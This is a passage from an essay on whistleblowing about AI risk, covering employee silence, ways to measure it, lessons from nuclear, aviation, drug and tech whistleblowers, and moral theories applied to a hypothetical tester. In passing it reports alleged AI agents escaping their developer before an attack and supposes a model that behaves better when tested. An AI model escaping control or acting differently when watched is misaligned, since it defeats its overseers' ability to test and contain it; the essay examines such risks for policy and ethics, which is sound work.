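The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company has an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack. No court has tested these allegations, and they concern the company's priorities, not whether it punishes critics. If they are true, staff had reason to doubt that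 a warning would change anything, even if they felt safe giving one.

### Critics who keep their jobs

Some AI employees do speak out. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who criticise company strategy online and challenge executives. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that sought-after researchers can get favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to speak publicly. Staff can sometimes change a decision too. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports one case, based on internal messages.

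Others speak through reporters. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that staff at leading AI companies had shared similar worries with researchers writing a report for the US government.

This evidence shows that fear doesn't silence everyone, but we can infer little from it about most employees. Two dozen people would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's staff even if all of them worked there. The best-known critics are also the people whose departure would hurt companies most. And someone who talks to a reporter anonymously may do so because they fear retaliation.

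AIWI argues that anonymous disclosures are now far more frequent than named ones, citing 16 anonymous safety cases from a single year and six named ones spread over many years. This is weak evidence because AIWI selected these 22 cases from more than 70 and gives no count of anonymous cases in earlier years.

Among Google DeepMind's British staff, fear coexists with open criticism. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), drawing on The Washington Post, reports that many of them signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment. This clarifies part of Google's vague survey answers. One employee said the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if no court would enforce it. Yet dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some openly compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff described all this to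 the Post anonymously.

Google now says new hires will face no restrictions after they leave, but it has not changed existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The change therefore does not yet help current staff, who know most about today's models.

Disputed dismissals can also frighten colleagues. Staff who can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers for being outspoken may decide to stay quiet, even if OpenAI didn't intend that. Sayidali and colleagues argue that Beiermeister's dismissal likewise sends a message to remaining staff, because almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

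Fear probably does little to stop well-known researchers from giving general opinions about AI risk, but much more to stop an ordinary employee from putting their name to confidential evidence about a particular model. There could therefore be a lot of public debate even while the most useful information stays inside the companies.

### How to measure silence

Counting reports does not measure how many employees stay silent, because a company with no reports may have no problems or may have staff who are too afraid to report them. Researchers would need to know how many employees saw something they considered dangerous, how many told someone, and why the others did not. An outside body could ask a random sample of staff at every frontier AI developer these questions each year. It should ask separately about fear of retaliation, doubt that anyone would act, and uncertainty about the evidence,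 since each has a different remedy.

Frightened people may not answer honestly, even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment can reduce this problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared reprisals". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of staff have kept quiet out of fear, and no individual has had to admit it. The method needs many respondents, because even with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error could be around nine percentage points.

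Companies could also help measure retaliation by tracking employees for two years after they raise concerns and comparing their pay, promotions, project assignments and departures with those of similar colleagues. This could reveal gradual penalties that an individual employee might never be able to prove. An outside auditor would need to make the comparison, because otherwise the company would learn who had reported anonymously.

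Interviews could help too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they never mentioned to senior managers. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, investigators could ask staff privately whether they had seen it coming and whom they had told. Anyone who foresaw the failure and told nobody would be a confirmed case of silence, and investigators could ask them why.

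## What do whistleblowers in nuclear power, aviation, medicines and earlier technology companies show?

Katyal counts more than fifty federal statutes with whistleblower protections, several of which cover industries where a mistake can kill many people. Insiders in those industries have an advantage over AI insiders because they have detailed safety rules and a specialist regulator whose staff can understand a technical report. Even so, some of the best-known whistleblowers waited years for a result and lost their careers. Famous cases are not a fair sample, but they show how each law works in practice.

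### Nuclear power

Section 211 of the *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* protects people who work for nuclear plants, their contractors or the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Employers may not punish them for telling the employer about a suspected breach of nuclear safety law, refusing to take part in one or testifying before Congress. Employees have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department takes more than a year to decide. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, they only have to show that their report contributed to the punishment.

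By law, the NRC may not delay action on a serious hazard because the person who reported it has also complained of retaliation. It also may not consider a Labor Department finding of no retaliation when it decides whether the hazard is real.

The NRC rule *§ 50.7 Employee protection* bars employment and settlement agreements that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from giving safety information to the NRC or the employer. "Discourage" is broad enough that a waiver of agency awards like the one in OpenAI's 2024 exit release might well break the rule if a nuclear plant used it.

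Such terms have been a problem in the nuclear industry. Joseph Macktal, an electrician at a Texas nuclear plant, settled a retaliation case against the contractor Brown & Root in 1986 on terms that limited his freedom to testify. He later tried to get out of the agreement. The Secretary of Labor rejected part of it in 1989 and all of it in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993).

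In 1992, George Galatis, a senior engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, found that its operator, Northeast Utilities, was moving all of Unit 1's hot fuel into a cooling pool whenever it refuelled the reactor. According to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*, federal guidelines let a plant of that age move only a third of the fuel, after 250 hours of cooling. Workers had sometimes started after 65 hours. The shortcut saved about two weeks of downtime at $500,000 a day, or roughly $7 million each time.

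Galatis feared that the pool could boil if the main cooling system failed. The company was supposed to analyse that failure in a safety report, but it had analysed the loss of a much less important system instead. According to TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, his supervisors denied the problem for 18 months, and the consultants they hired to prove him wrong agreed with him. He went to the NRC in 1994 and learned that its officials had known about the practice for a decade. In August 1995 he and a support group for nuclear whistleblowers petitioned the NRC to suspend the plant's licence. TIME put him on its cover the following March.

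By then the NRC had demanded a review of every system at Unit 1, with the results "submitted under oath". The company's engineers found more than 5,000 items to deal with. All three Millstone reactors shut down for repairs that cost at least $1 billion, and Unit 1 never reopened. The operator also paid a $2.1 million fine in 1997.

Northeast Utilities never dismissed Galatis, but colleagues left the table when he sat down to lunch, and some spread a rumour that he was an alcoholic. He left with a severance agreement in 1996 and trained as a minister. He told TIME, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

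The regulator only partly agreed with Galatis. The NRC (1999) concluded that the operator had shown "careless disregard" for its obligations, but that the violations had no safety significance because the safety margins had always held. An earlier technical review had found that Unit 1 could safely unload all its fuel. The NRC had an interest in playing down a practice it had tolerated for ten years, so its verdict isn't conclusive. But Galatis only had to show that the company had broken its licence, not that the practice was dangerous, and he could do that by comparing two numbers.

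An independent review published by the NRC (1996) found that Millstone's managers had for years not tolerated dissent, and that the company's own studies had identified the same problems since 1991. It also criticised the NRC, where some staff had treated workers' reports as a burden that kept them from more important duties. Most of those reports had little safety significance, but a few were serious. The NRC ordered the company to hire an outside body to check how it handled concerns, survey the workforce, and send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time. The order lasted until March 1999.

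### Confidential reports to NASA

Aviation has a separate system for people who want to report a hazard without accusing anyone. In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. United's pilots had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

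The reporting system that followed has run since 1976. NASA operates it because the FAA thought pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the steps:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else sends a report to NASA.
2. NASA checks it for crimes and accidents, which it refers to the authorities without removing names.
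3. For every other report, NASA sends back the strip that carries the person's name, stamped as a receipt, and keeps no copy.
4. Analysts remove other identifying details. They may then issue an alert or add the report to a public database.

If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the person can use the receipt to prove they reported it. The agency will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no other violation in the previous five years.

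NASA received 91,970 reports in 2016, and the FAA says the system has never had a breach of confidentiality while NASA has run it. Between 2007 and 2016, NASA got 887 replies to its alerts. In 21% of the replies, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 21% the recipient disputed the facts.

Connell, who directed the programme, says that it is not a whistleblowing system. It works best for honest mistakes and near misses, which people will describe freely if nobody will punish them. A mechanic whose manager is hiding defects needs someone to investigate the manager, which NASA doesn't do.

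### AIR21 and the Boeing whistleblowers

The mechanic would rely instead on a law from 2000, the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, or AIR21. It protects people who tell their employer or the federal government about a suspected breach of aviation safety rules. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the same complaint procedure, including the 90-day deadline. An employee who files a frivolous complaint can be made to pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

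AIR21 originally covered airlines and their contractors, so an aircraft manufacturer's staff had to argue that their employer counted as a contractor. In December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress passed a law that explicitly covered manufacturers' staff. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), engineers from Boeing and the FAA helped shape that law. One of them, former Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank, said that people had "creatively hidden or outright withheld" from the FAA flaws in the aircraft's system for alerting pilots.

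The report also describes an FAA engineer who told managers that the lithium-ion battery on Boeing's 787 could cause a catastrophic fire because it had no fireproof enclosure. The aircraft went into service without one. After battery fires grounded it, the FAA required a steel box like the one the engineer had proposed.

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, had less success with AIR21. He told supervisors he had seen metal shavings near the wiring for flight controls and that up to a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems had problems, according to Newsday's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*. The FAA upheld his complaint that the plant had lost track of defective parts and found that at least 53 were missing, Business Insider reported.

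Barnett filed his retaliation case on 16 January 2017, according to *Barnett v. Boeing 2021 AIR 00007 First Amended Complaint* (2024), and left Boeing that year. He later took his concerns to journalists. In March 2024, while lawyers were still questioning him for the case, he died by suicide. Citizen Digital's *Boeing settles lawsuit on wrongful death claim related to deceased whistleblower* reports that Boeing then settled a wrongful death claim for at least $50,000 and the retaliation claim for an undisclosed amount. Boeing said it had reviewed and addressed his concerns years earlier. More than seven years after he filed the case, no court had decided whether the company had punished him for raising them.

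The Senate report found that the FAA's office overseeing Boeing had 25 engineers and technical managers to supervise about 1,500 Boeing employees, or one for every 60. Those employees approved work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Over the next few months the FAA received more than 11 times as many whistleblower reports about Boeing as in all of 2023, according to TIME. Many employees had probably known about problems for some time and waited until they thought someone would listen, though some of the reports may have been minor complaints that the publicity encouraged.

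### Medicines

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government. The whistleblower files the case in secret, so that the Justice Department can investigate before the company finds out. If the department takes over the case and wins, the company may have to pay three times what the government lost, and the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. Drug companies are often sued under the act because public health programmes buy so many medicines.

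Dinesh Thakur used this law against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In 2004 his manager asked him to check the data Ranbaxy had given regulators. Thakur found that the company had invented test results for more than 200 products sold in over 40 countries. The manager took the findings to board members, who did not act on them, and both men eventually resigned. In August 2005 Thakur began writing under a false name to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. He sued in 2007, and in 2008 the FDA barred more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the United States.

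In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal share of the civil settlement. He had spent almost eight years on the case, and for most of that time he could not know whether he would be paid.

Such awards don't seem to attract only people who want money. The 26 people in the pharmaceutical study that Beri and Baker cite had all sued under the act and could have won large sums, but their three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

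AI insiders can already use the False Claims Act if a developer lies to a government customer. Suppose a company sells a federal agency a $20 million model after inventing safety test results, and a court finds the model was worthless to the agency. The company could owe $60 million, and the employee who exposed the fraud could receive $9 million to $15 million. Bommasani and colleagues add that some public-sector whistleblower protections may extend to companies that sell AI to the government. One federal law protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, although a company could argue that the danger has to involve the contract.

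David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, studied Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Using the medical records of 1.4 million patients, he found that high doses roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. He said his superiors pressed him to soften his conclusions, while FDA managers said he had not followed the agency's review process. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of results from its own trial. That November, Graham told a Senate committee that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death in the United States.

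Graham kept his job. He had a civil servant's protection against dismissal and the support of Senator Grassley, who chaired the committee and now sponsors the federal AI whistleblower bill. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand safety studies and new warnings after approving a drug. Graham's managers had the expertise to judge his evidence, but they also had an interest in defending the FDA's approval of the drug. The NRC was in a similar position when Galatis reported a practice that it had allowed for ten years.

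### Technology companies before generative AI

Social media and search companies had no specialist safety regulator in the United States, so their whistleblowers had to find other audiences.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. They included research that linked Instagram to poor body image among teenage girls. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, and testified to the Senate. Facebook disputed her account but did not sue her. She had made enough money from cryptocurrency to manage without a salary. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and in 2023 dozens of states sued the company over harm to young users. Haugen also told the SEC that Facebook had misled its investors, but the agency has never announced a case based on her complaints.

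**Sophie Zhang**, a data scientist at the same company, found that politicians in several countries were using fake accounts and pages to invent public support. Facebook took almost a year to remove a network that promoted the president of Honduras. It dismissed her in 2020 for poor performance, and she turned down about $64,000 in severance because the agreement would have barred her from criticising the company. She described her findings in a farewell memo to colleagues, which leaked, and later in the Guardian. Facebook removed some of the networks, but her memo about fake accounts in Honduras and Azerbaijan was harder to turn into an American political issue than the research on teenage girls that Haugen disclosed, and Zhang's disclosures had much less effect.

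Twitter dismissed its head of security, Peiter Zatko, in January 2022, also citing poor performance. That summer he told the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that about half of the company's employees had access to sensitive systems and that many of its servers ran outdated software. Zatko had the unusual legal advantage of being able to allege that Twitter had broken a specific commitment, because it had promised in a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to run a proper security programme. Twitter had agreed to pay him about $7 million over his departure, under a confidentiality agreement that still allowed him to go to Congress and government agencies. He later worked for the government on cybersecurity. It's hard to tell what his complaint changed at Twitter, because Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and replaced its leaders.

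Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in December 2020 was closer to AI, but it is doubtful that it was whistleblowing. She jointly led Google's team on AI ethics and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their bias and energy use. The paper drew mainly on published research and revealed no secret wrongdoing. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Thousands of people signed a letter supporting her, and Google's chief executive apologised for the doubts her departure had raised among staff. The dispute probably made the paper much better known. She founded an independent research institute a year later.

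Two women challenged nondisclosure agreements directly. Ifeoma Ozoma worked on public policy at Pinterest and left in 2020. She broke her NDA by writing on Twitter that the company had underpaid her and discriminated against her because she was Black. At the time, California law protected people who broke an NDA to speak about sex discrimination, but not race discrimination. Ozoma campaigned to close that gap, and the state's Silenced No More Act took effect in January 2022, about a year and a half after her first posts. She probably succeeded so quickly partly because the injustice was clear and the existing law needed only a small extension. The act still doesn't cover criticism of a dangerous product.

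Meta is holding Sarah Wynn-Williams to a non-disparagement clause, and her case shows what can happen when no such exception applies. Meta, then called Facebook, dismissed her in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused its executives of seeking favour with the Chinese government and ignoring harm to users. Meta called the claims outdated and false, and within days it obtained the arbitrator's order that bars her from promoting the book.

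The order did not bind her publisher, and *Careless People* became a bestseller. She also testified to a Senate subcommittee that April. In September 2025, a British member of Parliament said the threatened penalties had left her close to bankruptcy. Meta said it had not yet made her pay anything. The clause did not keep her evidence from the public, but what happened to her is a warning to anyone else who has signed such a clause.

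### Which lessons carry over to AI

Section 211 and AIR21 mainly protect people who report violations, so copying them would do little for Lena, the tester who suspects that a model behaves better when being tested. Galatis could point to a licence that limited how the plant could move its fuel, and Lena has no equivalent. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers should need official approval for frontier models, says ordinary whistleblower protections should work once regulators have defined what is illegal. But it adds that AI's novel risks may call for further protections or rewards.

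California's SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, much as the 2011 settlement held Twitter to its promises. But a framework is a weak substitute for an outside standard, because the company can rewrite it as long as it publishes a justification. Northeast Utilities could not have cut its cooling period from 250 hours to 65 that way.

AI also lacks an official body that can settle a technical argument. The NRC was able to order sworn reviews, keep reactors shut and eventually rule on how dangerous the fuel transfers had been. If Lena and her manager disagree about a test result, METR or Britain's AI Security Institute might have the expertise to judge, but neither can make the company accept its answer. The records of the NRC, the FAA and the FDA suggest that an AI regulator would need enough engineers and should send complaints about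 its own decisions to someone who did not make them.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Could it work for AI now? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting violations (section 211, AIR21) | Written safety rules | Only where a law or the company's own framework sets a rule |
| Ban on contract terms that discourage reports (NRC rule) | A list of people who may receive reports | Yes |
| Separate handling of the hazard and the employment dispute (section 211) | Someone independent to examine the hazard | Yes, by a board committee or outside evaluator |
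| Outside oversight of how a company handles concerns (Millstone) | Power to order it | Only if the company agrees or a court orders it |
| Confidential near-miss reports (NASA) | A trusted recipient and many reporters | In part |
| Share of the money recovered (False Claims Act) | A fraud that cost the government money | Only for sales to government |

The ban on contract terms that discourage reporting would be the easiest to copy. It doesn't require people to agree on which models are dangerous, and it would apply before anyone had spoken out. SB 53 already forbids contracts that prevent its covered employees from making protected reports, but the nuclear rule also covers terms that only discourage them.

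When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it would have helped to handle the hazard separately from the researchers' conduct. Public argument turned to what they had shared and with whom. An outside evaluator could have examined their concern about how models were monitored without deciding whether any of them had broken a rule.

A version of NASA's system could spread warnings between developers. If one company's model escapes from a test, its rivals need to know how it happened, just as TWA's pilots needed to hear from United's. But it would be harder to keep employees who report anonymous. Connell estimates that about 1.1 million people could report to NASA, and many of them have similar experiences, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A detailed account of an escape might identify the company, and perhaps the employee, even without names. The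 FAA can encourage reports by waiving a penalty, but an AI employee has more to fear from their employer, and NASA's promise would not bind a private company.

Documents matter even more when there is no regulator. Haugen had internal research that any parent could understand, and the leaked rules for Meta's chatbots had a similar effect in 2025. Lena's evidence is a pattern in test results that experts might interpret differently. A newspaper could publish it, but readers couldn't tell whether she or her manager was right.

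## When is whistleblowing about AI risk morally justified?

George Galatis showed that his nuclear plant had violated the terms of its licence, but he said afterwards that he would not blow the whistle again. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in his position has a duty to speak out or is only permitted to. AI insiders often face a harder choice than he did, because they have to decide before anyone can tell whether the danger is real.

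It also matters whom whistleblowers tell. According to Boot's *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (2022), going public through the media raises more ethical questions than reporting within the organisation or to the proper authorities.

### De George's five conditions

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test in 1981, in an article about engineers in large companies. His main example was the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the test. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if:

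1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm
2. they have told their superiors
3. their immediate superiors have not dealt with the problem, and they have tried every other channel inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong
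5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George called the first three conditions a "rule of thumb". He wrote that engineers may go public if they meet these conditions, not that they may do so only if they meet them, so someone who skips the board because the danger is immediate has not necessarily done wrong.

It takes more to make whistleblowing a duty than to make it permissible, because whistleblowers can lose so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator. Theranos's lawyers pursued him and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars as a result. On De George's view, nobody is obliged to make such a sacrifice for a disclosure that will probably fail.

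Better laws therefore create more duties to report, because an employee with a secure job and access to a powerful regulator has less excuse for staying silent. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) says that an agency with the power to act on reports is as important as protections for whistleblowers. The fifth condition will rarely hold where no official can stop a lawful release.

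### Davis's complicity theory

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that this standard theory does not fit the facts about whistleblowers. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger in cold weather in January 1986, but managers overruled him and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. His testimony to a presidential commission came too late to save them.

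Other whistleblowers reveal fraud or spying that has injured nobody, and many fail to stop what they report. De George's conditions would give few of them a duty to speak. His defenders can reply that Boisjoly's testimony might have prevented the next accident, but that reply does not apply to every case.

Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. On this view, employees must speak out if they believe that their firm is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. The belief must be justified and true. They do not have to show that speaking out will work, because the aim is to stop taking part in the wrong.

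The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory covers only current insiders and so excludes famous whistleblowers such as Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. It would also exclude Jacob Coxon and the other AI researchers who spoke publicly after resigning.

A second problem is that people who care mainly about their own part in a wrong may blow the whistle even when this does more harm than good. De George's fifth condition guards against that mistake, at least in deciding whether someone has a duty to blow the whistle.

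### Whistleblowing as part of the job

De George and Davis both picture a lone employee who turns against the company. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, the political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola argue that such individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think employees do have a duty to take part in their organisation's own practices of public accountability.

Jing (2024) argues in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that an organisation is a system of connected roles, so when one person abuses a role, the whole system works less well. Colleagues who report the abuse help the organisation correct itself. The company has obligations too, since employees cannot do this without a working channel.

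Jing objects that the account suits organisations that are already open and well run. In a secretive organisation where wrongdoing is systematic, the people who receive the report may be responsible for it. Frontier AI developers fall between the two, since they publish safety frameworks and some reporting policies but keep most test results secret.

Some legal scholars instead appeal to freedom of conscience, arguing that people may always act on their own moral judgement. Jing doubts that conscience is so independent, because social pressures shape it. At an AI company, a researcher whose friends all expect an AI catastrophe may see danger too readily, while one whose savings are in company stock may miss it.

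### Promises and loyalty

An employee who discloses confidential information usually breaks a promise. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* counts both this and disloyalty as moral transgressions. Colleagues who did nothing wrong may lose their jobs, and people may stop trusting each other.

How strongly a promise of confidentiality morally binds an employee depends on how the company obtained it. A researcher who accepts an ordinary NDA along with a well-paid job has made a serious commitment. Omar, the departing employee in the example based on OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, would be making a much weaker one if he signed, because the company was threatening to take stock he had already earned. Neither promise is enough to decide whether whistleblowing is justified, because the people a dangerous model might kill never agreed to it.

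Loyalty is more controversial. According to Oxford University Press, the philosopher Ronald Duska argues that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. If he is right, an employee who harms the company by reporting a danger does not betray it. But employees can still owe something to their coworkers. Some also join an AI developer because they believe in its stated mission, and they might see a warning as an act of loyalty.

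Even when a disclosure is justified, the employee may need to make amends for breaking a promise. They should break as little of it as possible, for example by revealing one test result instead of a whole folder.

Mowshowitz calls breaking confidentiality in these cases a duty to warn, not a right, and thinks employees who do it should accept the consequences. Doing so on those terms resembles civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly and welcome the penalty. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, distinguish whistleblowing from civil disobedience partly because whistleblowers can stay anonymous.

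### A 2% chance of disaster

Suppose Lena, the tester who suspects that a model behaves better when tested, thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. She has a suggestive pattern in her test results but no decisive document. Four equally competent colleagues have studied the same results, and each puts the chance at 0.01%. Her manager sides with them, and the launch is a month away.

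On Lena's estimate, the launch would cause 200 deaths on average. If she gives all five estimates, hers and her colleagues', equal weight, the chance falls to about 0.4% and the average to about 41 deaths, which is about four-fifths lower but still grave.

On a literal reading, Lena fails De George's first condition because she thinks the model will probably do no harm. But on that reading, an engineer who warned that an aircraft had a one in fifty chance of crashing would fail it too. If a serious risk is enough, Lena may go public once the board has rejected her concern.

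However, she has no duty to go public, because she does not meet the fourth condition. Her evidence did not convince her colleagues, who are the closest she has to reasonable, impartial observers.

Davis would mainly ask whether the company is doing serious wrong. If executives considered the employee's memo carefully and honestly disagreed, they may only be mistaken. But if they are hiding her results while telling customers that their tests reliably detect dangerous behaviour, they are deceiving those customers, and her own work makes the deception more convincing. On Davis's view, she would then have to speak out, however small her chance of success.

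Someone could also argue that exposing millions of people to a 0.4% chance of mass death without their consent is seriously wrong even if the company is honest about it. The complicity theory does not specify how large a risk must be for imposing it to be wrong, so people who accept it can still disagree about Lena.

On Ceva and Bocchiola's account, Lena must keep using the company's reporting channels because looking for faults is her job. If those channels fail, publishing would be an act of individual dissent, which Ceva and Bocchiola might admire but would not require.

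### The case for restraint

A disclosure can be a mistake even when the motives behind it are good. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

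In their model, the probability that at least one person acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of people and p is each person's chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one. Suppose publishing Lena's results would do more harm than good, and each of the five testers has a 16% chance of thinking otherwise. The probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. If the company launches ten models like this one, it can expect about six of the launches to lead to harmful good-faith disclosures. The public may then ignore warnings about a model that really is dangerous.

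Lena should therefore consider why she is the only one of five competent people who wants to publish. She may have noticed something the others missed, but she would also be the outlier if she had made the largest error. She can't undo publication, but she can take a few days to check her results and still publish before the launch.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position first share their data and reasoning. If they still disagree, each can allow for the chance that they are the outlier, or defer to the group or an existing institution. Their slogan for deferring is "comply in action, defy in thought." Lena could still believe that the model is dangerous without acting alone on that belief.

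Critics reply that progress often depends on people who refuse to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that proponents of the argument acknowledged in an early version that it might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church. In a later version, they accepted Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, as a beneficial exception. These examples show that the rule can't be absolute, but they are weak evidence about the average dissenter, because people tend to remember the dissenters who were right.

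A better reply is that the calculation assumes people make independent errors and care only about the common good. Lena's four colleagues have the same manager, probably own the same stock, and may have discussed the results before giving their estimates, so their agreement could be worth much less than four separate opinions.

The argument also applies to companies. If five developers each decide whether a kind of model is safe to release, the most optimistic one may release it even if the other four are right to hold back. Anyone who advises Lena to defer to other competent people should give her chief executive the same advice.

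These objections apply only weakly to a confidential report to an official. Such a report lets more people examine the evidence, which is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, and it does not settle whether the launch goes ahead. It may still break a promise, and the official could leak or misunderstand it, but those risks are far smaller than the risks of publication.

| Basis of the judgement | Taking the concern to the board | Confidential report to an official | Publishing the test results |
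|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm (De George) | Required before going public | Permitted if the board does not act | Permitted if the board does not act, but not a duty |
| Avoiding complicity (Davis) | Not enough if the wrong continues | May be enough if the official can represent the public | Required if the company is doing serious wrong and no official will act |
| Duty of the job (Ceva and Bocchiola) | Required | Required if it is part of the accountability system | At most praiseworthy |
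| Promises and loyalty | Permitted | Permitted if the danger is serious enough | Forbidden unless the danger clearly outweighs the promise |
| Avoiding lone action (Bostrom and colleagues) | Encouraged | Permitted | Forbidden while competent colleagues disagree |

Lena therefore has good reason to go to the board, and then to an official if the board does not act before the launch. The case for publishing her results is weak unless she finds better evidence or learns that the company is deceiving people.

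### Dangers that break no law

None of these moral accounts requires that a law has been broken. A definition by the scholar Peter Jubb, which Slavkovik and colleagues quote, covers "non-trivial illegality or other wrongdoing", whether it is "actual, suspected or anticipated". That would include wrongdoing involving a model the company has not yet released.

The law still matters morally. If legislators have considered a risk and allowed it, an employee who tries to stop the release is overruling people voters chose. But legislators can't have weighed a test result they have never seen. Transformer adds that catastrophic risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public knows it exists. A report to an official gives the government a chance to decide.

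LawAI advises legislators to consider how serious and how likely the harm is, because using a company's own safety policy as the standard would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies. The same reasoning applies in ethics, since a company should not become harder to criticise because it has promised less.

### Secrets that are themselves dangerous

The best evidence of a danger may also help someone cause it. Suppose a general warning from Lena has a 5% chance of making the company fix the model. At the pooled estimate of 41 deaths, the warning would save about two lives on average. Publishing the exact prompts that produce the dangerous behaviour might raise that chance to 10% and save about four.

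But if publishing the prompts also created a 0.1% chance that a criminal would use them to cause another disaster of the same size, it would cause ten deaths on average. On these invented figures, the more convincing disclosure does more harm than silence. Lena can avoid most of this risk by showing the prompts only to an official with the expertise and security to handle them.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. They may have been right about that, but they could have criticised the secrecy without explaining how the bomb worked.

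### The insider who helped build the model

Suppose Lena also designed the training method that she now suspects. She then seems to have a stronger duty to speak than an office cleaner who found the same results, because people normally have a stronger duty to deal with dangers they created. The complicity theory explains this difference better than the theory that the duty comes only from the ability to prevent harm, which implies that Lena and the cleaner have the same duty.

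But applied strictly, the theory would release Lena from her duty if she resigned, even though the company would keep using her method. More plausibly, leaving ends her responsibility for what the company does next, but not for what she has already made. *Obligatory Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) defends a duty based on complicity for civil servants, who also help carry out policies that others choose.

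Lena understands the model's faults better because she built it, but that may also distort her judgement. She could underestimate the danger out of pride or exaggerate it out of guilt, so she especially needs someone independent to check her evidence.

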